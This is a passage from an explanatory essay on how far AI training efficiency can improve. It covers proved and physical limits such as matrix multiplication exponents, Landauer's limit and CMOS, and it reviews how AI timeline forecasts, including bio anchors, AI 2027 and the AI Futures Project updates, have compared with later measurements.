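Forethought gives a historical reason to doubt that the limit is high. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 100 in three years, and Forethought knew of no much larger gain over any period. But efficiency gains at GPT-2's level of performance run out before gains at the frontier do, so this is only weak evidence against a high limit at the frontier. The MIT experiments on scale-dependent innovations also suggest that the frontier has more room for improvement.

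A slowdown in efficiency gains at GPT-2's level of capability would not show that leading models are close to their limit. Rapid gains at an older level also don't show that leading models could become much more efficient, since some of those gains come from distillation, which needs a stronger model to copy.

The distinction also makes the total of 12 orders of magnitude less reliable. The 5 in the third step measure how much less computation is needed to reach human-level performance, while the next 4 to 10 measure how much performance improves at fixed computation. Adding them makes sense only if a method as good as the brain's at 10^24 FLOP would be equally far ahead of present methods at 10^29 FLOP.

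Nobody could check a gain of 12 orders of magnitude directly, because the old method would need a trillion times as much computation to match the new one. Researchers would have to extrapolate a scaling law instead. With an exponent of 0.15, such a gain would shrink the reducible part of the pretraining loss by a factor of 63, and the law could easily break down before the loss fell that far.

The best-supported part of the estimate is the 2 or 3 orders of magnitude between current training runs and human learning, because the brain already achieves that efficiency. The rest depends on the seven guesses. Some are probably too low and others too high, but it would be surprising if better data and freedom from biological constraints brought no improvement at all. The limit is therefore likely to be several orders of magnitude above present methods, but 12 orders of magnitude is only one reasonable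 figure within a very wide range.

### How long the room for improvement would last

If efficiency grew exponentially until it reached the limit, the number of years this took would be the remaining orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Twelve orders of magnitude would take about 25 years at 3x a year and 15 years at 6x.

| Room for improvement | Where the figure comes from | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
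|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | Matching the brain, starting from GPT-6 Astra | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 6 | Low end, starting from 10^26 FLOP | 13 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 9 | Midpoint, starting from 10^26 FLOP | 19 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| 12 | Forethought's midpoint | 25 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| 15 | Forethought's high end | 31 years | 19 years | 15 years |

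If efficiency improves 3x a year, even 6 orders of magnitude of further improvement would be enough for the next ten years. At 10x a year, Ho's best guess for the current rate once later training is included, they would run out in six years. Progress would also reach the limit sooner if AI-assisted research accelerated it. Even at 3x a year, matching the brain's efficiency would cover only the first six years, so a steady trend beyond that requires methods that learn more efficiently than people do.

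Growth would probably slow before efficiency reached the ceiling. In its model of an intelligence explosion, Forethought assumes that the returns to research fall by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. If research effort grows steadily, efficiency then follows a Gompertz curve. It would improve by 7.6 orders of magnitude in 25 years, compared with 12 if the trend held steady.

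Forethought warns that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sooner if further improvements need experiments that nobody can afford. They might also stay near their current level until efficiency is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling, which would look more like a logistic curve. The shape of the curve can matter as much as the height of the ceiling when forecasting the next ten years. In the earlier calculation, a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 10^12 and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10^4 both gave about 8,600x.

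### A problem with a proved limit

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that algorithmic gains will taper off as they did for sorting. Quicksort (1959) was a huge improvement on bubble sort (1956), while later methods such as Timsort (2002) were only slightly better. But sorting levelled off because any method that sorts a list by comparing its items needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and quicksort already comes close to that on average. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for learning. In the discussion, the author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the essay's weakest.

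Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, now has a proved limit too. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, which people long assumed was the minimum. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and found that seven are enough. Splitting large matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81 multiplications.

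The smallest exponent that any method for multiplying two n × n matrices can achieve is called ω. By 2024, mathematicians had shown that ω is at most about 2.371. Writing down the answer already takes n² steps, so ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, is 9/4. OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in early October 2026 that methods with this exponent exist, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives one explicitly. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, according to the proof, a faster method would make it possible to compress certain networks below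 their provable minimum size.

Most experts had therefore expected more room for improvement than there was. They made the opposite mistake about multiplying whole numbers. Many believed n log n steps was the best possible, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a method that takes fewer. Both problems have exact definitions, and mathematicians had studied them for more than fifty years. Guesses about the limits of learning, which has no such definition, deserve less confidence.

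The same collection includes a lower bound relating the memory a method uses to the number of examples it needs, but only for one narrow learning task, a form of regression. To prove a similar bound for anything like a language model, researchers would first have to define mathematically what the model must learn and from what data.

Even an exact exponent doesn't determine how much computation AI needs in practice. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 10^12 multiplications with the usual method. OpenAI's theorem also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications for n × n matrices, which is 5 × 10^8 here. The proved limit would allow up to 2,000 times fewer multiplications than the usual method.

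However, a real method might save no computation, because an exponent ignores constant factors. If a method took a million times n^(9/4) multiplications, it would need fewer than the usual method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows and columns, far larger than those in current neural networks. The theorem's minimum also leaves out additions, but real chips use time and energy to add numbers and to move them to and from memory. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing.

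More importantly, the theorem covers exact products of arbitrary matrices, which AI developers don't need. They can round the numbers, skip parts of the network as mixture-of-experts models do, or find a way to learn the same thing from less data. All of these reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance without violating the theorem, which doesn't limit how few matrix multiplications learning requires.

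### Physical limits on chips

Chips do have a known physical limit, at least as long as they erase information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it has a single fixed value, and the laws of thermodynamics require the lost disorder to reappear elsewhere as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum:

energy per erased bit = k_B · T · ln 2

T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly. The University of Cambridge's *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation* gives the example of a register, a small store inside a processor, that loses its old contents when new data arrives.

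To turn this into a limit on computation, Forethought estimates how many bits each operation erases. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and produces 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. One joule could then power at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with about 10^13 today. The possible improvement is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reports as roughly 6.

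The result depends heavily on the figure of 10. The online essay *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* assumes about a million erasures per operation, which would leave room for only about a 30x improvement. One commenter thought a million was excessive. The essay notes that chips use more transistors than a calculation needs so that they run faster, and that designers could use fewer if they accepted slower chips. A million is therefore better read as a description of current chips than as a physical minimum.

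Landauer's limit also assumes infinitely slow operation. Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, develops a theory of the extra energy that computers lose by working at a finite speed. So even with perfect engineering, useful chips would fall some way short of the full 6 orders of magnitude.

*Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (2024) reaches a similar figure for hardware that updates a network's parameters inside the memory that stores them. It projects that training a network with 10^15 parameters could take 10^8 to 10^9 joules (roughly 30 to 280 kilowatt-hours), which is 6 to 7 orders of magnitude less than its projections for current hardware. The agreement only weakly supports these estimates because both describe ideal devices that nobody has built.

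CMOS, the present chip technology, has a much nearer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models the energy that CMOS chips lose through switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. It estimates a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than the chips of the time, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

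Computers have become about 10^15 times more energy-efficient since ENIAC, an early electronic computer of 1946, an average improvement of 1.6x a year. At this pace, a further 200x improvement would take about 12 years from 2023, so the CMOS limit could slow the growth of computation in the 2030s, long before Landauer's limit matters.

Reversible computing could in principle go beyond both. A reversible operation keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. An ordinary adder turns 3 and 5 into 8 and discards the inputs, while a reversible one could output 8 and 3, so the 5 can be recovered. Because nothing is erased, Landauer's limit does not apply. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional CMOS as fast approaching its practical limits and examines reversible circuits as a way forward.

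Such circuits save energy partly by switching slowly, so a company would need more of them to do the same work in the same time. They would pay off only if electricity were expensive compared with chips. The savings from any improvement in FLOP per joule likewise depend on how much of the total cost is electricity. If chips account for most of the cost of training, making them 200 times more energy-efficient would make training far less than 200 times cheaper.

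## How forecasters allow for a changing trend and how they have fared

Nobody knows where the ceiling on efficiency is or when growth will slow, so most detailed AI forecasts use Monte Carlo simulation rather than extending a single trend line. Forecasters choose a range for each uncertain quantity, draw a random value from each range, and calculate the future that follows. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurs. Tadepalli used this method for the two conditions of an intelligence explosion. Forecasts differ mainly in how the simulated trend can change.

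### Caps, weights and slowdown dates

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* outlines the method. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, then how much computation would be needed to train a comparable neural network with the methods of the time. She then adjusted the training estimate for algorithmic progress.

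Cotra didn't know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six and gave each a weight. She also capped the total gain from better algorithms. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that she assumed the required computation would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of only 1.2x to 1.4x a year. At that pace, even a cap of three orders of magnitude would take 20 to 35 years to reach, so the assumed rate mattered far more than the cap. Her model also limits spending: the cost of the largest training run rises quickly until it reaches 1% of GDP, then grows only as fast as the economy.

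Forecasters can also treat the date of a slowdown as uncertain. In 2022, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla did this for training computation by having growth return from the fast pace of the deep learning era to its older, slower pace at a random date. The same can be done for efficiency. Suppose it grows 3x a year until a slowdown that is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, and 1.5x a year afterwards. After five years, there is an even chance of the full 243x gain and a 10% chance of less than about 15x. After ten years, the median gain is about 1,800x, compared with 59,000x on the unbroken trend. This technique suits a forecaster who expects a shortage of money or chips to cause the slowdown, since the timing of a shortage has little to do with how close efficiency is to its ceiling.

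Epoch AI's forecasting model of 2023 combined several limits and let users change them on a website. By default, efficiency grew from a baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5x), which the model then adjusted for possible differences between image classifiers and transformative AI. The ceiling had a median of about 5.2 orders of magnitude above the level of the early 2020s, with an 80% interval from 2.2 to 12. If v is the gain without a ceiling and L is the ceiling, the gain in the model is:

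A = L·(1 − e^(−v/L))

The ceiling lowers the gain by 5% when v is a tenth of L and by 37% when v equals L. At the baseline rate, the median ceiling would reduce efficiency in 2030 by less than 1%, but a ceiling at the bottom of the interval would hold it to about 180x instead of 1,600x.

The model's default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median date was 2029, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Models with limits typically have this long tail because, if growth in spending and efficiency slows before effective compute reaches the required level, closing the remaining gap can take decades. Epoch AI warned that models of this kind can overstate the likelihood of very long timelines, and did not present the results as its overall view.

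Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model uses a probability distribution for the distance to the efficiency ceiling. Its other two main inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research and the returns to research, r. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, and r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so the distance determines how long an explosion can last. If r starts at 1.5, it drops below 1 a third of the way to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. Progress would then keep accelerating until efficiency had risen 10,000-fold if the ceiling were 12 orders of magnitude away, but only about 20-fold if it were 4.

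### A worked mixture

To see when a ceiling starts to matter, suppose efficiency grows 3x a year, or 0.477 orders of magnitude, until it reaches a ceiling and stops growing. The ceiling is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 12 orders of magnitude above today's level. After t years, the gain in orders of magnitude is 0.477t or the ceiling, whichever is smaller.

| Years ahead | Ceiling of 4 | Ceiling of 8 | Ceiling of 12 |
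|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 9.5 |

A forecaster doesn't need to know the ceiling to forecast five years ahead, but at 20 years the three cases range from a gain of 10,000x to 3.5 billion x, and the average depends on how it is calculated. The mean of the three multipliers is about 1.2 billion x, nearly all of it from the highest case. The median is 100 million x, and averaging the orders of magnitude gives about 15 million x. It is therefore better to report the whole distribution than one expected gain.

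The growth rate is uncertain too. Suppose it is equally likely to be 2x, 3x or 6x a year, whatever the ceiling. This gives nine equally likely cases at each horizon. The variance of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, then divides into a part due to the growth rate alone, a part due to the ceiling alone, and a part due to how they combine. (A higher ceiling helps only if growth is fast enough to reach it.)

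| Years ahead | Range of gains, in orders of magnitude | Share due to growth rate | Share due to ceiling | Share due to combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 to 3.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.0 to 7.8 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 15 | 4.0 to 11.7 | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| 20 | 4.0 to 12.0 | 18% | 67% | 15% |

After a little more than 14 years, the ceiling replaces the growth rate as the main source of uncertainty. Until then, a better measurement of the current rate improves the forecast more than a better estimate of the ceiling does.

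The five-year result depends on leaving out low ceilings. Adding a fourth, equally likely ceiling at 2 orders of magnitude reduces the growth rate's share at five years from 100% to 73%. The growth rate still matters most, but there is now a one-in-four chance that efficiency can't rise more than 100-fold. A simulation can't account for possibilities its designers left out, such as a low ceiling or a sudden break.

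The weights are judgements as well. If the forecaster holds growth at 3x and raises the probability of the lowest ceiling from a third to 60%, splitting the rest equally, the average gain at 20 years falls by a factor of about 19. At ten years it falls by a factor of only 1.6, and at five years it doesn't change. Reasonable people could easily disagree that much about the probability of the lowest ceiling, and no measurement available today would settle the disagreement.

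### A model in which progress can slow or accelerate

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one of the most detailed current forecasting models. The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The forecast starts from the trend in METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.

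Three mechanisms can change the trend. Computation and staff may grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money or recruitment. AI can speed up the research by taking over more of it. Each doubling of the time horizon may also be easier than the last, even without help from AI. The forecasters argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upward.

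After coding, the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. With the median settings, improvements in taste alone would not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Progress eventually levels off as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

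The assumed shape of the trend has a large effect on the forecast date. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that with his settings, replacing the upward-bending curve with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent data, the predicted date became 2030.

The forecasters also adjust their results by hand. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. This is a crude way to account for structural uncertainty, but it is better than treating the simulated range as complete. For the time horizon trend, the forecasters cite a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. That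 supports extrapolating the time horizon for several years but not for thirty.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies this approach and reaches broadly similar conclusions. The agreement suggests that the extra detail matters little, but it doesn't show that the shared assumptions are right. In the simpler model, automation comes latest if ideas quickly become harder to find or if AI takes over tasks slowly. METR says the two main uncertainties are the measurement of algorithmic progress and how much real work AI can automate at a given level of effective compute.

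### The dispute over AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's earlier model supported *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The model estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later.

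The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, showed that this curve would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if AI began with a time horizon of one nanosecond and a superhuman coder needed one of a trillion years. The forecasters had also fixed the 10% figure rather than giving it a range, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

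In another test, titotal fitted two upward-bending curves to METR's 11 data points. The first was the kind used in the AI 2027 model, and the second accelerated more gently. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well, so the data couldn't distinguish between them. But by 2030, the first curve gave an infinite time horizon, while the second gave one of a few months.

The critique found problems in the rest of the model too. Running the model's equation backwards implied that AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the speed-up from AI tools at only 3–30%. The written explanation described a curve fitted to a research benchmark, but the code used the forecasters' own guesses instead. A popular graph of the AI 2027 prediction did not come from the model.

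Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points, withdrew one of their arguments for the curve, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model and that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they considered some acceleration plausible, especially for very long tasks, and thought titotal's alternative curve less likely than theirs. They said that if the time horizon had no built-in acceleration, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower, though still above 10%. They also argued that no forecast of this kind could avoid intuitive estimates, and that publishing the least bad model lets others criticise and improve it.

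The critique is right about the curve. A forecaster with 11 points and no strong theory should give several shapes substantial weight and show how the answer changes between them. But the reply is right that leaving acceleration out is also a choice. A plain exponential assigns no probability to acceleration, which has since happened in several measures of AI progress. Publishing the code also made the dispute possible. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, for example, describes setting the probability of the suspicious curve to about zero before reading the critique.

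When the group replaced the model in December 2025, the date for a superhuman coder with median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The biggest correction, about two of those five years, came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before full coding automation, not from changing either curve. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The forecasters hadn't noticed that they were assuming this, and because the mistake was in the model's equations, no range of inputs would have accounted for it. Slower growth in computation and staff added about a year, as did including computation for experiments, and the rest came from revised estimates.

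### Forecasts from 2020 and 2022 against later measurements

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a rare comparison of efficiency forecasts with later measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). One question was how far the efficiency of training image classifiers would improve by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar converted the answers into halving times and compared them with Cotra's assumptions and with Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate.

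| Source | Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for 2025 to 2100 | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2x to 1.4x | 7x to 32x |
| XPT superforecasters, for 2024 to 2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5x | 76x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, from past data | 0.75 years | 2.5x | about 10,000x |

Both forecasts were far below the measured rate. It is too early for a final judgment, because most of the years they cover are still to come and progress on image classifiers could slow. Cotra was also forecasting progress toward transformative AI, which she expected to be harder than progress on a narrow task. She said she had spent very little time on this input.

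The superforecasters were more cautious about spending and hardware prices. They expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that one had already cost $61 million in 2023. Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. With the superforecasters' median inputs, her model gives a 20% chance that developers could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% with her own inputs. Most of the difference comes from the forecasts of spending and hardware prices.

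The superforecasters also seem to have distrusted the model itself. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, almost ten times the median of 3.75% they gave when the organisers asked them directly.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged her premises impressively accurate but her conclusion roughly twenty years too late. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical and argues that the serious error was her estimate of how much computation human-level AI requires.

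A rough calculation suggests that Cotra's efficiency forecast could explain about half of the twenty years. She expected hardware prices to halve and spending to double every 2.5 years, which, combined with her efficiency rates, gives 1.1 to 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year. Using the measured efficiency rate instead raises this to 2.1, so growth that would have taken from 2025 to 2050 would finish between 2038 and 2040. This calculation ignores her caps and the changes in her growth rates over time, and an error in the required computation could explain much of the rest. The twenty years are also the difference between her forecast and newer ones, not between her forecast and the actual arrival of transformative AI.

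Later models were wrong in a similar way. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which added AI-assisted research to Cotra's approach, originally gave 2040 for human-level AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both computation and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating those inputs without changing the model's structure brings the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

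### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recent forecasts mostly concern AI capabilities rather than training efficiency, but they show how people handle a trend that may have changed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

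| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
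| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then stayed on the fast trend. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. Giving both trends equal weight was reasonable given the evidence, but a single number between them hides the fact that either could continue. A mixture of the two would have shown a wide range that included the actual outcome.

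His second mistake was to think of benchmark scores in percentage points. If a score is doubling steadily, the step from 10% to 20% takes as long as the step from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects the score to rise only from 10% to 12% in that time will forecast much too little progress.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

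AI 2027 erred in the other direction, though by less. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and revised this to about 75% in July. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%. The combined figure depends on the averaging method. It was 58–66% when predictions were grouped by category before averaging, and 75–84% when they were averaged individually. Even this scenario, the fastest-moving, underestimated the revenue of the largest AI company, which it put at $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

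### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The same group's forecasts moved quickly in 2026. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was around the end of 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to the middle of 2028 after new models followed the faster time horizon trend. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2070 for Lifland and 2050 for Halstead.

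In August, the group also began forecasting from AI revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers), rather than from the time horizon alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), each forecaster chose weights for the three methods. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. On these estimates, the extra speed must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

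That date depends on the size of the uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4x, while a METR study that probably underestimated the effect found 1.04x to 1.2x. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 4x would bring the date forward to autumn 2027, and starting from 1.2x would delay it to spring 2029. Still, the three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging.

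In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to imply a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

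One of their methods keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate. Its median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new data if the model is basically right, but if at most 4% of simulations pass, the forecast depends on a few extreme combinations of inputs. A surprise of this size may also mean that the equations are wrong, in which case the surviving simulations match the data for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and reached no strong conclusion.

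The new dates therefore deserve less confidence than one might expect from the number of methods behind them. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic alone, and METR's estimate of the speed-up has a wide range. The direction of the update is easier to defend, since the observed acceleration was larger than all three forecasters had expected. The size of the group's revisions is a fair indication of how uncertain any single version of its forecast is. In December 2025 the group's new model gave dates several years later than before, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder about two years earlier.

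### Short tasks inside the companies

Benchmark scores can also rise much faster than AI's usefulness in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by factors of 111 and 114.

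For the best models available on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Much real research lacks the clear instructions and computer-checkable answers that benchmark tasks have.

The trend could still hold despite a large gap. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 33 is less than two years of progress, so real work could lag behind the benchmark by that much. A bigger problem for forecasters is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the lag would grow each year, and so would the error in a date taken from the benchmark.

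But four months is a short period, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth of tasks of a certain length are impossible, no AI can reach 80% success at that length. The extrapolation has its own weakness, because it infers time horizons from general capability scores instead of measuring them directly.

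Todd and Naam can both be right, since most of Todd's examples are benchmarks. One exception is revenue, which also grew faster than most people expected. Customers evidently pay for AI that is unreliable on long tasks. For forecasting AI-assisted research, internal data better show how much work AI can do unsupervised, while METR's assessment better shows whether research has sped up.

### How much a short record can settle

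Most of the recent misses come from the same event, the acceleration that began in 2024, so they are not independent. A forecaster would have done well on mathematics, programming and time horizons, or missed on all three, depending on whether they expected the acceleration to continue. The recent record is therefore closer to one observation than to dozens of whether a recent acceleration tends to last. The hindcasts on older technologies, by contrast, covered 53 different trends.

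Todd's five forecasts are also too few to show much about his calibration. Three of the outcomes fell within his intervals. If these were 80% intervals and the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of the five within their intervals about a quarter of the time.

Efficiency forecasts are even harder to score, because the outcome is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues' updated interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year, so forecasts of 2x and 20x would both be compatible with the data. Cotra's 1.2x to 1.4x falls below the interval, but the measurements don't support a much stronger conclusion than that.

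Recent success also doesn't show that a forecast assumed the right distant ceiling, because at 3x a year all three ceilings in the worked mixture imply the same progress for the first 8.4 years.
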